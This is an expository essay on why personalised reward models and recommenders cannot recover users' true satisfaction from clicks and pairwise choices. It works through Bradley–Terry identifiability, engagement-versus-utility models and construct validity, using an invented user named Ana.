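# Validating personalised reward models when users' satisfaction cannot be observed

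## What a personalised reward model learns, and what its data leave out

A reward model is a statistical model that gives a numerical score to a reply or an item, and is trained to predict which of two options people prefer. Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning chatbots. In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, developers train a reward model on their choices, and they then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. A global reward model gives a reply the same score for every user, while a personalised reward model gives a score that depends on the user, learned from that user's past feedback and usually also from the feedback of similar people.

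A personalised reward model's score is useful to the extent that high scores go to options that serve the user well. This is a question of validity, the degree to which a score measures what people use it to measure. But the training data record what people picked or rated, and often nobody can check whether those picks turned out well for them.

### From Ana's choices to a score

Ana is an invented user whose assistant lists articles for her to read each morning and drafts replies to her messages during the day. It offers two drafts of each reply, and she sends one. The reward model learns only from the assistant's log of which articles she opens, which drafts she sends and an occasional thumbs-up.

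Suppose that she has to choose between draft a, which is formal, and draft b, which is chatty. Most reward models turn such picks into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two drafts, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. It does this by increasing the sum, over all pairs, of the logarithm of σ(score of the picked draft − score of the rejected draft).

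The formula uses only the difference between two scores. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that adding any constant to all of a user's scores for a given prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. The scores therefore have no natural zero. A score of 4.2 does not show that a draft is adequate, and when both drafts are poor, the less poor one still gets the higher score. Ana may well have a point below which she would prefer no draft, but comparisons between drafts cannot show where it is.

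The formula also treats choice as partly random. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) spells out the assumption behind this, which is that the user has a true set of weights on the qualities of a reply, and that each pick is an independent draw whose odds depend on the weighted difference between the two replies, divided by a "temperature". At a low temperature the user nearly always picks the higher-scoring reply; at a high one the pick is close to a coin toss. According to the paper, the fitted weights can be read as the user's true weights only if this assumption holds, and even then they are the weights that govern her choices.

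The personalised version puts the user into the score:

P(user u prefers a to b) = σ(r_u(a) − r_u(b))

Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, use an equivalent form and note that the global model is the case in which one ignores u. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates the drawback with one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. A shared model averages the two preferences and scores the replies about equally, which suits neither person. More generally, if a share p of users picks the formal draft, the best-fitting single lead for that draft is log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for an even split and about 0.85 when 70% of users pick it. With a 70% share, the global model puts the formal draft first for everybody, including Ana, even if she belongs to the other 30% and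 would send the chatty one every time.

### Where the data come from, and what they have to be like

A personalised model can learn from Ana's own past choices and from those of people like her. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) compares a method that trains a separate reward model on each user's data alone with methods that also learn patterns many users share. Ana's own choices are more obviously relevant, but there are few of them, so most methods also use other people's data in some way.

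One way to borrow from other users is to assume that tastes vary along a few common directions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes one such method, LoRe, in which all users share the same directions and each user has their own weight for each direction. The whole population's data determine the directions, so Ana's picks need only determine her weights. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), on image generation, splits the weights into a common part and a personal deviation, and penalises large deviations. If Ana has made only three comparisons, her weights stay close to everyone else's, and they move away as she makes more.

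Choi and colleagues build a network that links each user to each reply they have judged. Their method marks each link as positive or negative and passes information along the links for several steps. Ana's profile can then reflect people who judged none of the same replies as she did, if a chain of other users and replies connects them to her. A new user who has made a few comparisons gets a profile averaged from the existing users whose predicted preferences best fit those comparisons.

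Inferring satisfaction from either source requires assuming that people usually picked the option that served them better. Borrowing from other users through collaborative filtering, the family of methods that includes CoPL, also relies on users with similar histories having similar preferences. To infer satisfaction this way, we must further assume that people who make similar choices are satisfied by similar options.

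Suppose Ana often opens articles with alarming headlines and regrets most of them. The method will match her with other people who open alarming headlines, and their clicks will raise the scores of such headlines in her list whether they enjoy the articles or regret them. *Personalize at Test Time* reports that sharing evidence across users can reduce the variance of individual estimates. An accidental click by Ana matters less when the estimate also draws on a thousand other people's choices. But averaging only reduces errors that differ from person to person, so it doesn't correct an error that everyone in the group makes in the same direction.

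### What it would mean for Ana to be satisfied

A user's choice of an article, her liking of it in the moment, her judgement of it on reflection and its actual benefit to her are different things, and any of them can go well while the others go badly. Ana chooses an article about mistakes that ruin people's pensions when she opens it from her morning list. She likes it in the moment, reading the first few paragraphs with interest. In the evening she judges, on reflection, that it told her nothing she didn't know. Two months later she moves some savings because of a remark near the end, and the actual benefit depends on whether this leaves her better or worse off.

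A user's satisfaction, in the sense that matters for validating her reward model, is how well an option in fact served her by her own considered standard. The closest thing she can report is her judgement on reflection, which may be wrong if she lacks the relevant facts. Whether an option benefited her is a question of fact, but her standard determines which facts count. If she reads pension articles purely for amusement, for example, the state of her savings is irrelevant. Clicks, thumbs-ups and return visits are proxies, which developers can observe and use in place of satisfaction.

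*MTRec* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, gives a simple case in which the proxy fails. Someone clicks on a news story because of its attractive headline and feels uncomfortable after reading it, but the click looks the same as one from a delighted reader. A person may also skip a video they like because they have already seen something similar on another platform, and the skip then counts as dislike.

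The remedy in *MTRec* is to infer the private feeling after each action, which the paper calls a "mental reward", from the whole sequence of a user's behaviour. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from what someone does to the goal that would explain it, and it assumes that users act to maximise their accumulated mental reward. A reader who felt bad after a story will probably click on fewer stories of that kind, so her later clicks are some evidence of her earlier feelings. But the assumption is close to the one that the headline example put in doubt, applied to a series of clicks instead of a single click. If a reader keeps going back to stories that upset her, the method will infer that she is satisfied. In a seven-day live test on a short-video platform, the system raised average viewing time by 7%. The viewers may have been happier, but viewing time would also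 go up if the videos had merely become harder to stop watching.

A choice may also reflect no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that this happens often in the comparisons on which developers train reward models. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People also form preferences on the spot, from whatever the wording or order of the options brings to mind.

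Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some variation reflects a weak preference, as when someone picks a over b in 75% of contexts, and that training on it can be defensible. (In the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 points.) But they object that a model of random choice doesn't distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from a habit that follows the layout of the screen. If Ana sends whichever draft is on the left three times out of four, and the formal draft always appears on the left, her model will learn that she likes formality. They also accept that many everyday comparisons, where one reply is clearly better, probably rest on stable preferences. Their concern is mainly with judgements on values and other contested or unfamiliar matters, so it applies more to how Ana's assistant handles a quarrel with her sister than to whether it spells her name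 correctly.

### Why satisfaction goes unobserved

Data on satisfaction are often missing because nobody asked the user. People seldom give ratings, because rating takes effort and interfaces get in the way, as *MTRec* observes, so developers use clicks instead. In principle, this gap is the easiest to close, because the assistant could ask Ana each evening whether an article had been worth her time.

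In other cases, users rate a response before they know its result. Ana gives a thumbs-up to a firmly worded letter to her landlord and sends it. She can't tell whether firmness was wise until the landlord answers three weeks later. Her thumbs-up was sincere, but it reflected her prediction of how the letter would turn out, so a model trained on it learns what she predicts will work.

The rejected option is a harder problem because Ana never tried it. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates the distinction between search and experience qualities that Nelson introduced into economics in 1970. A buyer can determine search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspecting the product before purchase. Experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, cannot be determined beforehand, and economists call a product an experience good when these qualities matter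 most.

Articles are experience goods in this sense. When Ana opens one of five, she has compared only their headlines, and she never finds out what the other four articles were like. Drafts are a mixed case. She can read both in full before she sends either, so tone and length are search qualities, and her pick is decent evidence about them. How the recipient will take the message is an experience quality, and she finds that out only for the draft she sends.

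Nelson also worked out that a sensible buyer deals with experience qualities by trying a fixed number of brands and then sticking with the best of them. Repeat purchases are therefore better informed than first purchases, and a return visit from Ana should likewise be better evidence than a first click. But her loyalty shows only that she preferred something to the few alternatives she had tried. In Nelson's model, buyers sample the brands they have seen advertised most often. Ana chooses from a list compiled by the assistant, so its earlier scores largely determine which articles she can try. If the model scores long essays too low in the first week, she may never open enough of them to correct it.

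Users cannot judge some goods even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added these to Nelson's classification as credence goods. Medical treatment and car repairs are the usual examples. A driver whose car runs again may still not know whether it needed the new part. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a later treatment in the *American Economic Review*, explains that buyers can observe how much a product benefited them but cannot tell whether they received the type or quality they needed. Sometimes they can't even tell which type or quality they received. An expert seller can diagnose what the buyer needs.

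Ana cannot always judge how well her assistant has served her. For example, she gets a letter from the tax office, sends the reply the assistant drafted, pays a small penalty and hears no more about it. She is relieved and gives a thumbs-up, but she has no way to know whether she owed the penalty. Although asking her, waiting for the outcome and getting her to try the other draft would each close one of the gaps described earlier, all three rely on her own verdict, which is in doubt here. A tax adviser could look at the letter, but could judge only the tax question and would have to learn from Ana how much she would pay to be rid of the matter.

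### Reliability, criterion validity and construct validity

Psychologists measure things they cannot observe, such as anxiety and intelligence, and their terms are useful in Ana's case. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. If Ana sees the same two drafts two weeks apart and picks the same one both times, her choice is reliable to that extent.

Reliability doesn't establish validity. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one person reads as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Someone who always reads it as "informative" will give very consistent ratings that reflect real preferences, but about something other than what the researcher meant to measure. Similarly, Ana might click on the same alarming headline every time she saw it and regret it every time. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that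 researchers should ask whether a person has stable preferences before personalising a reward model. That seems right but incomplete for present purposes, because someone can have a stable preference for things that serve them badly.

Criterion validity is a test's agreement with an accepted standard. In the usual study, as Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the investigator gives people the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion from the same people, and correlates the two. An employer may not care how well applicants manipulate blocks, as long as their scores on a block test predict how well they will work.

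Researchers most often test a personalised reward model by setting aside some of each user's comparisons, training the model on the rest, and reporting held-out accuracy, which is the share of the reserved comparisons in which the model scores the chosen option higher. This tests how well the model predicts recorded choices, which is the right criterion for a business that only wants to predict clicks. But a recorded choice may not show whether the user was satisfied, and collecting more choices does not by itself make them a better measure of satisfaction.

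Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation for every case in which no available criterion is "entirely adequate" to define the quality of interest. (A construct is an attribute that the theorist postulates and assumes the test reflects.) Otherwise, they observed, investigators would have to check each criterion against a more ultimate standard, and that standard against another, without end. Validating a personalised reward model is such a case when satisfaction cannot be observed. Clicks, thumbs-ups, return visits and even Ana's evening verdicts all bear on her satisfaction, but none of them can serve as the final standard for the others.

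They state what the construct should be related to, then check whether the test behaves accordingly. In their main example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find a correlation of 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and one of 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, while the correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible. These results support the anxiety interpretation, because the ambition interpretation would have predicted a different pattern. No single correlation is enough to decide between the two, so the whole pattern has to be considered, including the correlations that are negligible.

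Sometimes the results give rough bounds on validity. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, which they define as independent of knowledge. If its scores correlate at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If they correlate at 0.60 with an imperfect but relevant laboratory task, one can tentatively estimate that the share that reflects creativity is 36% or more. Similarly, if satisfaction as Ana understands it is independent of how alarming a headline is, any correlation between her model's scores and how alarming the headlines are could be used to set an upper limit on the model's validity, even though nobody has observed her satisfaction.

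A measure can become better than the standard by which people first judged it. People got their original idea of temperature from touch, and they first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with it. Thermometers later proved more consistent between observers, and their readings fitted simple physical laws, so nobody now uses touch to correct a thermometer. Similarly, a reward model that started from Ana's thumbs-ups could conceivably come to track her satisfaction better than the thumbs-ups do. But people came to trust thermometers over touch because of regularities that had nothing to do with touch, so closer agreement with thumbs-ups would not be enough to show that the reward model had surpassed them.

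Cronbach and Meehl write that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'", and that one validates a way of drawing inferences rather than the test itself. The scores from Ana's model might be good evidence about the tone she wants in a letter but poor evidence about which tax reply is in her interest. A single figure for the whole model would hide that difference.

Ana's case also suggests some of the predictions researchers would have to test. If the scores track satisfaction, Ana should still think the higher-scoring of two articles is better after reading both. Changing only an article's headline should barely change its score. An adviser who reads high-scoring tax replies should find them sound. If a prediction failed, researchers would need fresh data to find out whether the model was measuring something else, the theory of what satisfies Ana was wrong, or the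 study was a poor test of either.

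## Theory: what choices can and cannot reveal about satisfaction

Researchers need such checks because they cannot use Ana's picks alone to separate her satisfaction from the other things that influence her choices. This is true however many picks the assistant records and however well the model predicts them, and the proof takes only a few lines of algebra.

### Why picks cannot separate satisfaction from temptation

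Write s_u(x) for how well option x would satisfy user u, and b_u(x) for everything else that draws her to it, such as temptation, habit or its position on the page. The total pull of the option is the sum of the two. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, then:

P(u picks x over y) = σ([s_u(x) + b_u(x)] − [s_u(y) + b_u(y)])

If we add any amount d(x), which can differ between options, to s_u(x) and subtract it from b_u(x), their sum stays the same for every option, and so does every choice probability. Choices therefore determine the differences between options' sums, but give no information about how each sum divides between satisfaction and everything else.

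Suppose article A has an alarming headline and little in it, with s = 1 and b = 2, while article B is useful but dull, with s = 2 and b = 0. The pull of A is 3 and the pull of B is 2, so Ana opens A with probability σ(1), or 73% of the time, although B would satisfy her more. An analyst who assumes there is no temptation could set b = 0 for both articles, with s = 3 for A and s = 2 for B. This analyst would predict Ana's clicks as well as someone who knew the true values, but would be wrong about which article satisfies her more.

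Held-out accuracy cannot reveal the mistake. Both versions predict that Ana will open A, and both are right 73% of the time, which is the best any model can do on this pair. Another million clicks would give a more precise estimate of the one-point lead, but they would not reveal the mistake either. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value, and satisfaction is not identifiable from choices.

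The gap also appears in practice. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, cite laboratory studies of online news reading and of Spotify sessions in which users disliked half of the content they had clicked on.

Choices can still be good evidence of satisfaction when b is the same for both options, because b then cancels out of the formula and the lead is a difference in satisfaction. Developers can also measure some parts of b by experiment. For example, if Ana sends whichever draft is on the left three times out of four and the assistant swaps the drafts at random, she will send the formal one 75% of the time when it is on the left and 25% of the time when it is on the right. These shares correspond to leads of 1.1 and −1.1. Their average, zero, is her preference for the formal draft, and half the difference between them, 1.1, is the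 pull of the left-hand side. The method works because the assistant can move a draft without changing it. It would not work for the temptation of a gossip column, which nobody can remove without also removing some of what Ana values about the column.

A limit on how much b can differ between two articles would also help. If the difference is never more than 2 points, an article that leads another by more than 2 points (a share of picks above 88%) must be more satisfying. But the limit would have to come from something other than the choices.

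### Why similar users do not solve the problem

Averaging over people like Ana cannot remove an error they share, and much of b may be shared. Suppose that b for article A averages 2 points and varies between people with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging over 100 people reduces the personal variation to about 0.2 points but leaves the shared 2 points, so the model estimates the wrong quantity more precisely.

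Differences between users don't reveal satisfaction without further assumptions. Suppose Ben gets the same satisfaction from the two articles as Ana does, but alarming headlines affect him half as much, so his b for A is 1. The pull of each article on him is then 2, and he opens them equally often. The contrast with Ana shows that something draws her to A more strongly than it draws him, but not how strongly it draws him. An analyst who assumes Ben is immune will conclude that the articles are equally satisfying, when B is better by one point. To get the right answer, the analyst would have to know that Ben is half as susceptible as Ana, or find someone who is immune. Even attributing the contrast to temptation requires assuming that Ana and Ben get the same satisfaction from the articles.

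Factorised reward models, such as LoRe, have the same limitation. One of their common directions could capture a shared weakness for alarming headlines as easily as a shared interest in pensions, and the model would fit the data equally well either way.

### When more engagement means less utility

The algebra so far concerns single choices. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine the same problem for whole sessions of reading or watching. They compare a platform to a host who refills the bowl after seeing that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. In their model the platform wants users to be happy but can see only how long they stay.

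The user in the model has an impulsive self, "system 1", and a forward-looking self, "system 2", and the paper treats system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. Three things happen as she works through a feed:

- Each item is worth v̄ to system 2 on average while she is still interested, and costs her W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing.
- After each item she remains interested with probability q, which the paper calls the span of the content. Otherwise she has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to her.
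- With probability p an item appeals to system 1, and she moves on to the next one automatically. Only when an item has no such appeal can system 2 decide to leave. The paper calls p the "moreishness" of the content.

A session therefore has a part that she wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and a part in which she has had enough but carries on, which lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. If she visits at all, this gives:

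Expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

She foresees all this and stays away if her expected utility is negative. With v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the formulas give the following results as the platform makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness p | Average items per session | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
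| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tested each step would see sessions get longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

Long sessions can also be a good sign. With p = 0, raising q from 0.5 to two-thirds lengthens the average session from 2 items to 3 and raises utility from 4 to 6. Even with more detailed records of session length, the platform could not tell whether it had raised p or q, because swapping their values leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. For example, content with q = 0.6 and p = 0.2 has the same distribution as content with q = 0.2 and p = 0.6, with an average of 2.75 items. With v̄ and W as before, the first is worth 4.75 to the user and the second is worth 1.

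In the model, engagement is a reasonable guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, because users then lose little when the platform chooses content for engagement. Suppose that p is never above 0.05, that value per item is always within 0.1 of 3, and that the best content for the user keeps her for 2 items. The theorem then limits her loss to about 0.56, out of a utility of about 4. But the platform cannot tell from session lengths whether its content meets these conditions. They could hold for Ana's morning articles but not for a feed of short videos.

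Two of the paper's assumptions matter for validation. The first is that the user can accurately forecast what a visit will be worth, so she never keeps returning to a platform that makes her worse off. The second is the stipulation that only system 2's preferences count. A reader who rejects this stipulation can accept all the mathematics and still deny that the impulsive sessions did any harm.

### When the platform never offers the better option

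Engagement and utility can diverge even when nobody gives in to temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The choice of what to show can also make engagement and utility diverge.

A hypothetical service shows each visitor two articles. Of its visitors, 80% prefer popular articles and 20% prefer niche ones, but the service doesn't know which kind a new visitor prefers. If it shows two popular articles, 90% of the majority and 50% of the minority open one, which makes 82% of all visitors. If it shows one of each, 80% of both groups open the kind they prefer. A service that maximises immediate clicks will therefore show two popular articles. But if opening an article is worth 1 to a visitor who prefers its kind and 0.1 to one who doesn't, the popular pair yields 0.73 per visitor and the mixed pair yields 0.80.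 The service can't detect this loss from its log, because it never shows the minority a niche article that they could have picked.

A service that gives more weight to future clicks would start with the mixed pair, because visitors' choices then show which kind of article each of them prefers. Suppose it can later show everyone two articles of the kind they prefer, and 90% open one. Its click rate is 2 percentage points lower at first but 8 points higher on later visits, and its users are better off even though it never measures their satisfaction.

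This result is encouraging for a model like Ana's because it means varied recommendations can repair some of the damage done by a narrow list. But it depends on visitors opening the article they will value more when they see both kinds. If popular articles also had more alarming headlines, some of the minority would open those, and the service would misclassify those visitors.

### What each way of recovering satisfaction assumes

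To estimate s, an analyst needs an observation that does not contain b, or one in which b's share is known. Researchers have looked for one in deliberate complaints, ratings, return visits and the overall pattern of a user's feedback. Each time, they have had to make an assumption that they cannot confirm from the choices themselves.

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) start by assuming how a single behaviour, the anchor, relates to value. Their anchor is pressing "See less often" on a notification that Twitter's algorithms selected. They assume that a user never does this to a notification she values.

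One button can be used to calibrate all the other behaviours. As a simplified example, suppose users press the button on 10% of the notifications they clicked on but did not value, and never on those they valued. If they press it on 4% of all the notifications they clicked on, then they did not value 40% of those notifications, and a click indicates value with probability 0.6. The same calculation works for replies, retweets and combinations of behaviours. It requires that the button carry information about value whatever else the user did, that no other behaviour depend on the button, and that, once a user has pressed it, her earlier actions add no further information about value.

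The 10% in the example is hard to estimate because nobody observes how often users press the button on things they don't value. Milli and colleagues estimated the missing quantities by comparing notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones, and that a valued notification produces the same behaviour in both groups. They warn that this method is rough. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, users would click more on its selections for reasons other than value, and b would again affect the estimate.

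The results also depended heavily on a diagram the modeller draws to show which behaviours influence which. In the final version, fitted to three days of data, a click indicated value with probability 0.65 and a reply with probability 0.93. A version that left out the influence of clicking and opening on whether users pressed the button gave 0.32 and 0.57 for the same data. Milli and colleagues had good reason to prefer the final version, because they found that users were more likely to press the button after clicking or opening. But they also judged the versions by whether the results looked sensible, for example whether a retweet counted for more than watching a video. That is a fair test of internal consistency, but it would not detect a measure that ranked behaviours plausibly and was wrong about particular notifications.

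For Ana, the anchor might be a button that hides an article. The assumption would fail if she hid articles that upset her but she was glad to have read.

*Ratings and outside options.* Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two attributes for each user: enrichment, which is what the user genuinely wants from it, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. Choices follow a weighted average of the two, and ratings follow another weighted average:

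Choice score = λ_C × enrichment + (1 − λ_C) × temptation

Feedback score = λ_F × enrichment + (1 − λ_F) × temptation

The central assumption is that λ_F is greater than λ_C, meaning that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. This is plausible because rating usually involves more reflection. It is also much weaker than assuming that ratings are free of temptation.

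If the weights are known, there are two equations in two unknowns, which can be solved for enrichment. If only the order of the weights is known, the scores may not determine which of two items is more enriching. Suppose that an alarming article has a choice score of 5 and a feedback score of 4, and a plain one has scores of 2 and 3. With λ_C = 0.25 and λ_F = 0.5, the alarming article's enrichment is 2 and the plain one's is 5. With λ_C = 0.25 and λ_F = 1, their enrichments are 4 and 3. Both pairs of weights have the assumed order and fit the scores exactly, but they rank the articles in opposite orders. Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights together with everything else, and they also assume that a few underlying dimensions describe everyone's tastes. This additional assumption could narrow the range of answers, but it too has to be right.

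They also consider what the user could do instead of using the platform. The platform can see when she picks an outside option but not which one, so they assume that the choice scores of these options follow a normal distribution and that brief surveys can establish how enriching the options are on average. The outside options provide the zero point that comparisons between drafts lack. They also explain why an accurate satisfaction score may not be enough to make someone better off, since the person may still choose to do something else. For example, one of the three researchers ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later.

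In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, Anwar and colleagues' recommender gave users more enrichment than four simpler ones, including when it had to estimate the attributes from past choices and ratings. But the simulated users followed the paper's own behavioural model. Another test used real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, which does not record the options people chose from. Anwar and colleagues reconstructed the choices by simulation, assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone, and treated the resulting estimates as the truth. The tests show that the method works if the behavioural model is correct, but not that real users weigh enrichment and temptation in this way.

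In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) use temporal point processes, statistical models of when events happen, to try to separate utility from engagement. Anwar and colleagues describe the approach as using the probability that a user returns as a sign of her long-term satisfaction.

The timing of visits can separate temptation from satisfaction if their effects wear off at different speeds. Suppose that every article Ana reads makes her more likely to open the app again, and that the part of this effect due to temptation halves every day while the part due to satisfaction halves every 30 days. After ten days, about a thousandth of the temptation effect is left, compared with 79% of the satisfaction effect. Her visits after that would reflect almost only satisfaction.

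The model by Kleinberg and colleagues gives independent support to the general idea, because whether a user visits at all contains information that her behaviour during a visit does not. The two kinds of content produced identical sessions when the value of the user's alternatives, W, was 1. If W rises to 1.5, she still visits for the content with the longer span, which is now worth about 3.4 to her, but stays away from the more moreish content, which would leave her slightly worse off.

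Habit is the obvious threat to this approach. If Ana has become used to reaching for her phone at breakfast after months of alarming headlines, then temptation has a lasting effect, and the model will count it as satisfaction. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habit formation may play a major part in overconsumption and that their model leaves it out. A user whose assistant handles her messages may also return every day simply because her work requires it.

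*Interaction-grounded learning.* Maghakian and colleagues do not decide in advance what most feedback means. Their system shows a user some content, observes a signal such as a click, a skip or a dislike, and tries to infer a reward that it never sees. They note that this is impossible without assumptions about how the content, the user and the signal are related. They assume that each user expresses satisfaction in the same way whatever the content, but that different users may express it differently. For example, one user may skip what she hates, while another skips what he has already seen.

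The method uses the feedback to predict which item the user saw. Under the assumption, a signal can only improve this prediction if the user's reaction to that item was unusual. Suppose each of ten articles has a 10% chance of appearing. If Ana's signal raises the probability that she saw article 3 to more than 20%, the method classifies her as not indifferent to it. The threshold is twice the original probability because the method also assumes that users are indifferent more than half of the time and that each signal reveals the user's state without error. The second of these assumptions is false of real data, as Maghakian and colleagues say, because people sometimes click by accident.

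An unusual reaction can be delight or disgust, and the method needs at least one signal with a known meaning to tell them apart. Maghakian and colleagues used dislikes as a signal known to be negative. They also ran a version without this signal on data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. Compared with the service's existing system, that version increased dislikes by 34% (95% interval 14% to 56%) and reduced likes by 5%. It had learned to provoke strong reactions of either kind. The version that used the dislike signal had 7% more clicks and 3% more likes, but the intervals for both included no change. Its interval for dislikes ran from a 25% fall to a 27% rise.

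For Ana's articles, the main assumption removes b by definition. It implies that, among articles that satisfy her equally, she is no more likely to click on those with alarming headlines than on the others. If she is more likely to, her clicks help the method infer that she saw such an article, and the method counts the temptation as reward.

### The case for revealed preference

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. Someone who takes this approach could accept the derivation at the start of this section and draw the opposite conclusion. If no possible choice could distinguish two ways of splitting Ana's pull towards an article, then perhaps there is no fact about which is correct, and "satisfaction" is something the analyst has invented.

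The view has strengths. Ana knows far more about her circumstances than any developer does, and she gives up time or money when she makes a choice but almost nothing when she gives an opinion in a survey. She might say she regrets the alarming articles because she thinks a serious person ought to regret them. An analyst who classes her taste for gossip as temptation and her taste for pension articles as satisfaction may just be applying their own preference for pension articles.

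The methods above give this critic some support. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the designer's anchor and diagram give "value" its meaning, and that different choices would give it subtly different meanings. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the forward-looking self is the real one. Anwar and colleagues describe the decision as a choice about which "self" to serve.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that a choice cannot be interpreted without some idea of the motive behind it. In one of his examples, a guest politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two, although she likes apples just as much in both cases. Sen also argued that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right although it leaves them worse off. When Ana sends a formal reply because she feels she owes it to her employer, her choice is deliberate and her own,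 but it isn't evidence that the formal draft served her better.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman made the different point that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Ana opens an article because she believes it will explain her pension. If the headline misled her, her click shows only that she wanted the article it described. We can't infer what she thinks of the real article without knowing what she expected, and her expectations are as hidden as her satisfaction. This considerably weakens the charge of invention, since revealed-preference theorists also need an unobserved state of mind to interpret her click.

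Defenders of revealed preference can reply to Sen by describing the options more fully. The guest's choice between "taking the last apple in company" and "going without" is then not inconsistent. But if options are described this fully, hardly any two choices are between the same options, so past choices are less useful for predicting future ones. The fuller description also reintroduces the guest's motive as part of the option.

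A better reply is to look at more kinds of choice. If Ana regrets reading alarming articles, she should be willing to switch them off when the assistant offers a filter. Anwar and colleagues cite models in which the economists Gul and Pesendorfer treat temptation as an attribute of options and study how it affects people's willingness to commit themselves in advance. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly suggest that if more of a platform's users choose to add break reminders to their feeds as engagement rises, the extra engagement is probably making them worse off. On this view, satisfaction does differ from temptation, and people reveal the difference when they choose which options they will have later.

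That seems right, and it gives researchers a test that does not rely on what users say. But Ana may leave the filter off because she never opens the settings page, so choices about settings have their own b. And if she switches the filter on in the evening, then clicks on the one alarming headline that gets through the next morning, her choices alone can't settle which one better reflects what satisfies her. The most natural way to settle it is to ask which choice she would stand by, knowing how both turned out. This uses her own considered standard rather than one the analyst invented, but any number the analyst puts on it from clicks alone would still be a guess.

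## Sparse histories and new users

Even unlimited choices would not reveal Ana's satisfaction, and a real assistant sees very few of her choices. PRISM, for example, is a dataset in which people from around the world talk to language models and judge the replies. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) dropped PRISM users with fewer than six dialogues, and the 1,287 who remained still had only about six each.

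Feedback is sparse when each user has rated or responded to very few of the possible options. A cold start occurs when a user or an option has little or no recorded feedback. Ana is a new user on the day she installs the assistant, and an article published this morning is a new option because nobody has opened it. A new system has no log, so there is no feedback from similar users to draw on.

An AI reply is usually a new option. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that the number of possible texts is V^K, where V is the number of word pieces in a model's vocabulary and K is the maximum text length it can handle. Even the smallest values they mention, 32,000 and 2,048, give a number with more than 9,000 digits. Two users will hardly ever see the same draft, so a model has to score each draft from its text because it cannot look up how other people liked it.

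### What three comparisons settle

The usual solution is the one behind LoRe, a weighted sum of features that all users share:

r_u(x) = w_u · φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

Here φ(x) is a list of numbers that describe option x, and w_u is the list of user u's weights. For a new user, only the weights have to be estimated from the user's own choices.

Suppose there are two features, warmth and brevity, and Ana has chosen between two drafts three times.

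| Comparison | Warmth, picked minus rejected | Brevity, picked minus rejected | What follows if she always picks the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | w₁ is positive |
| 2 | −1 | +2 | w₂ is more than half of w₁ |
| 3 | +2 | −1 | w₂ is less than twice w₁ |

We learn a lot from these three picks. If we draw the two weights as an arrow on a plane, the arrow could have pointed in any direction before the picks, and only about a tenth of those directions remain possible after them.

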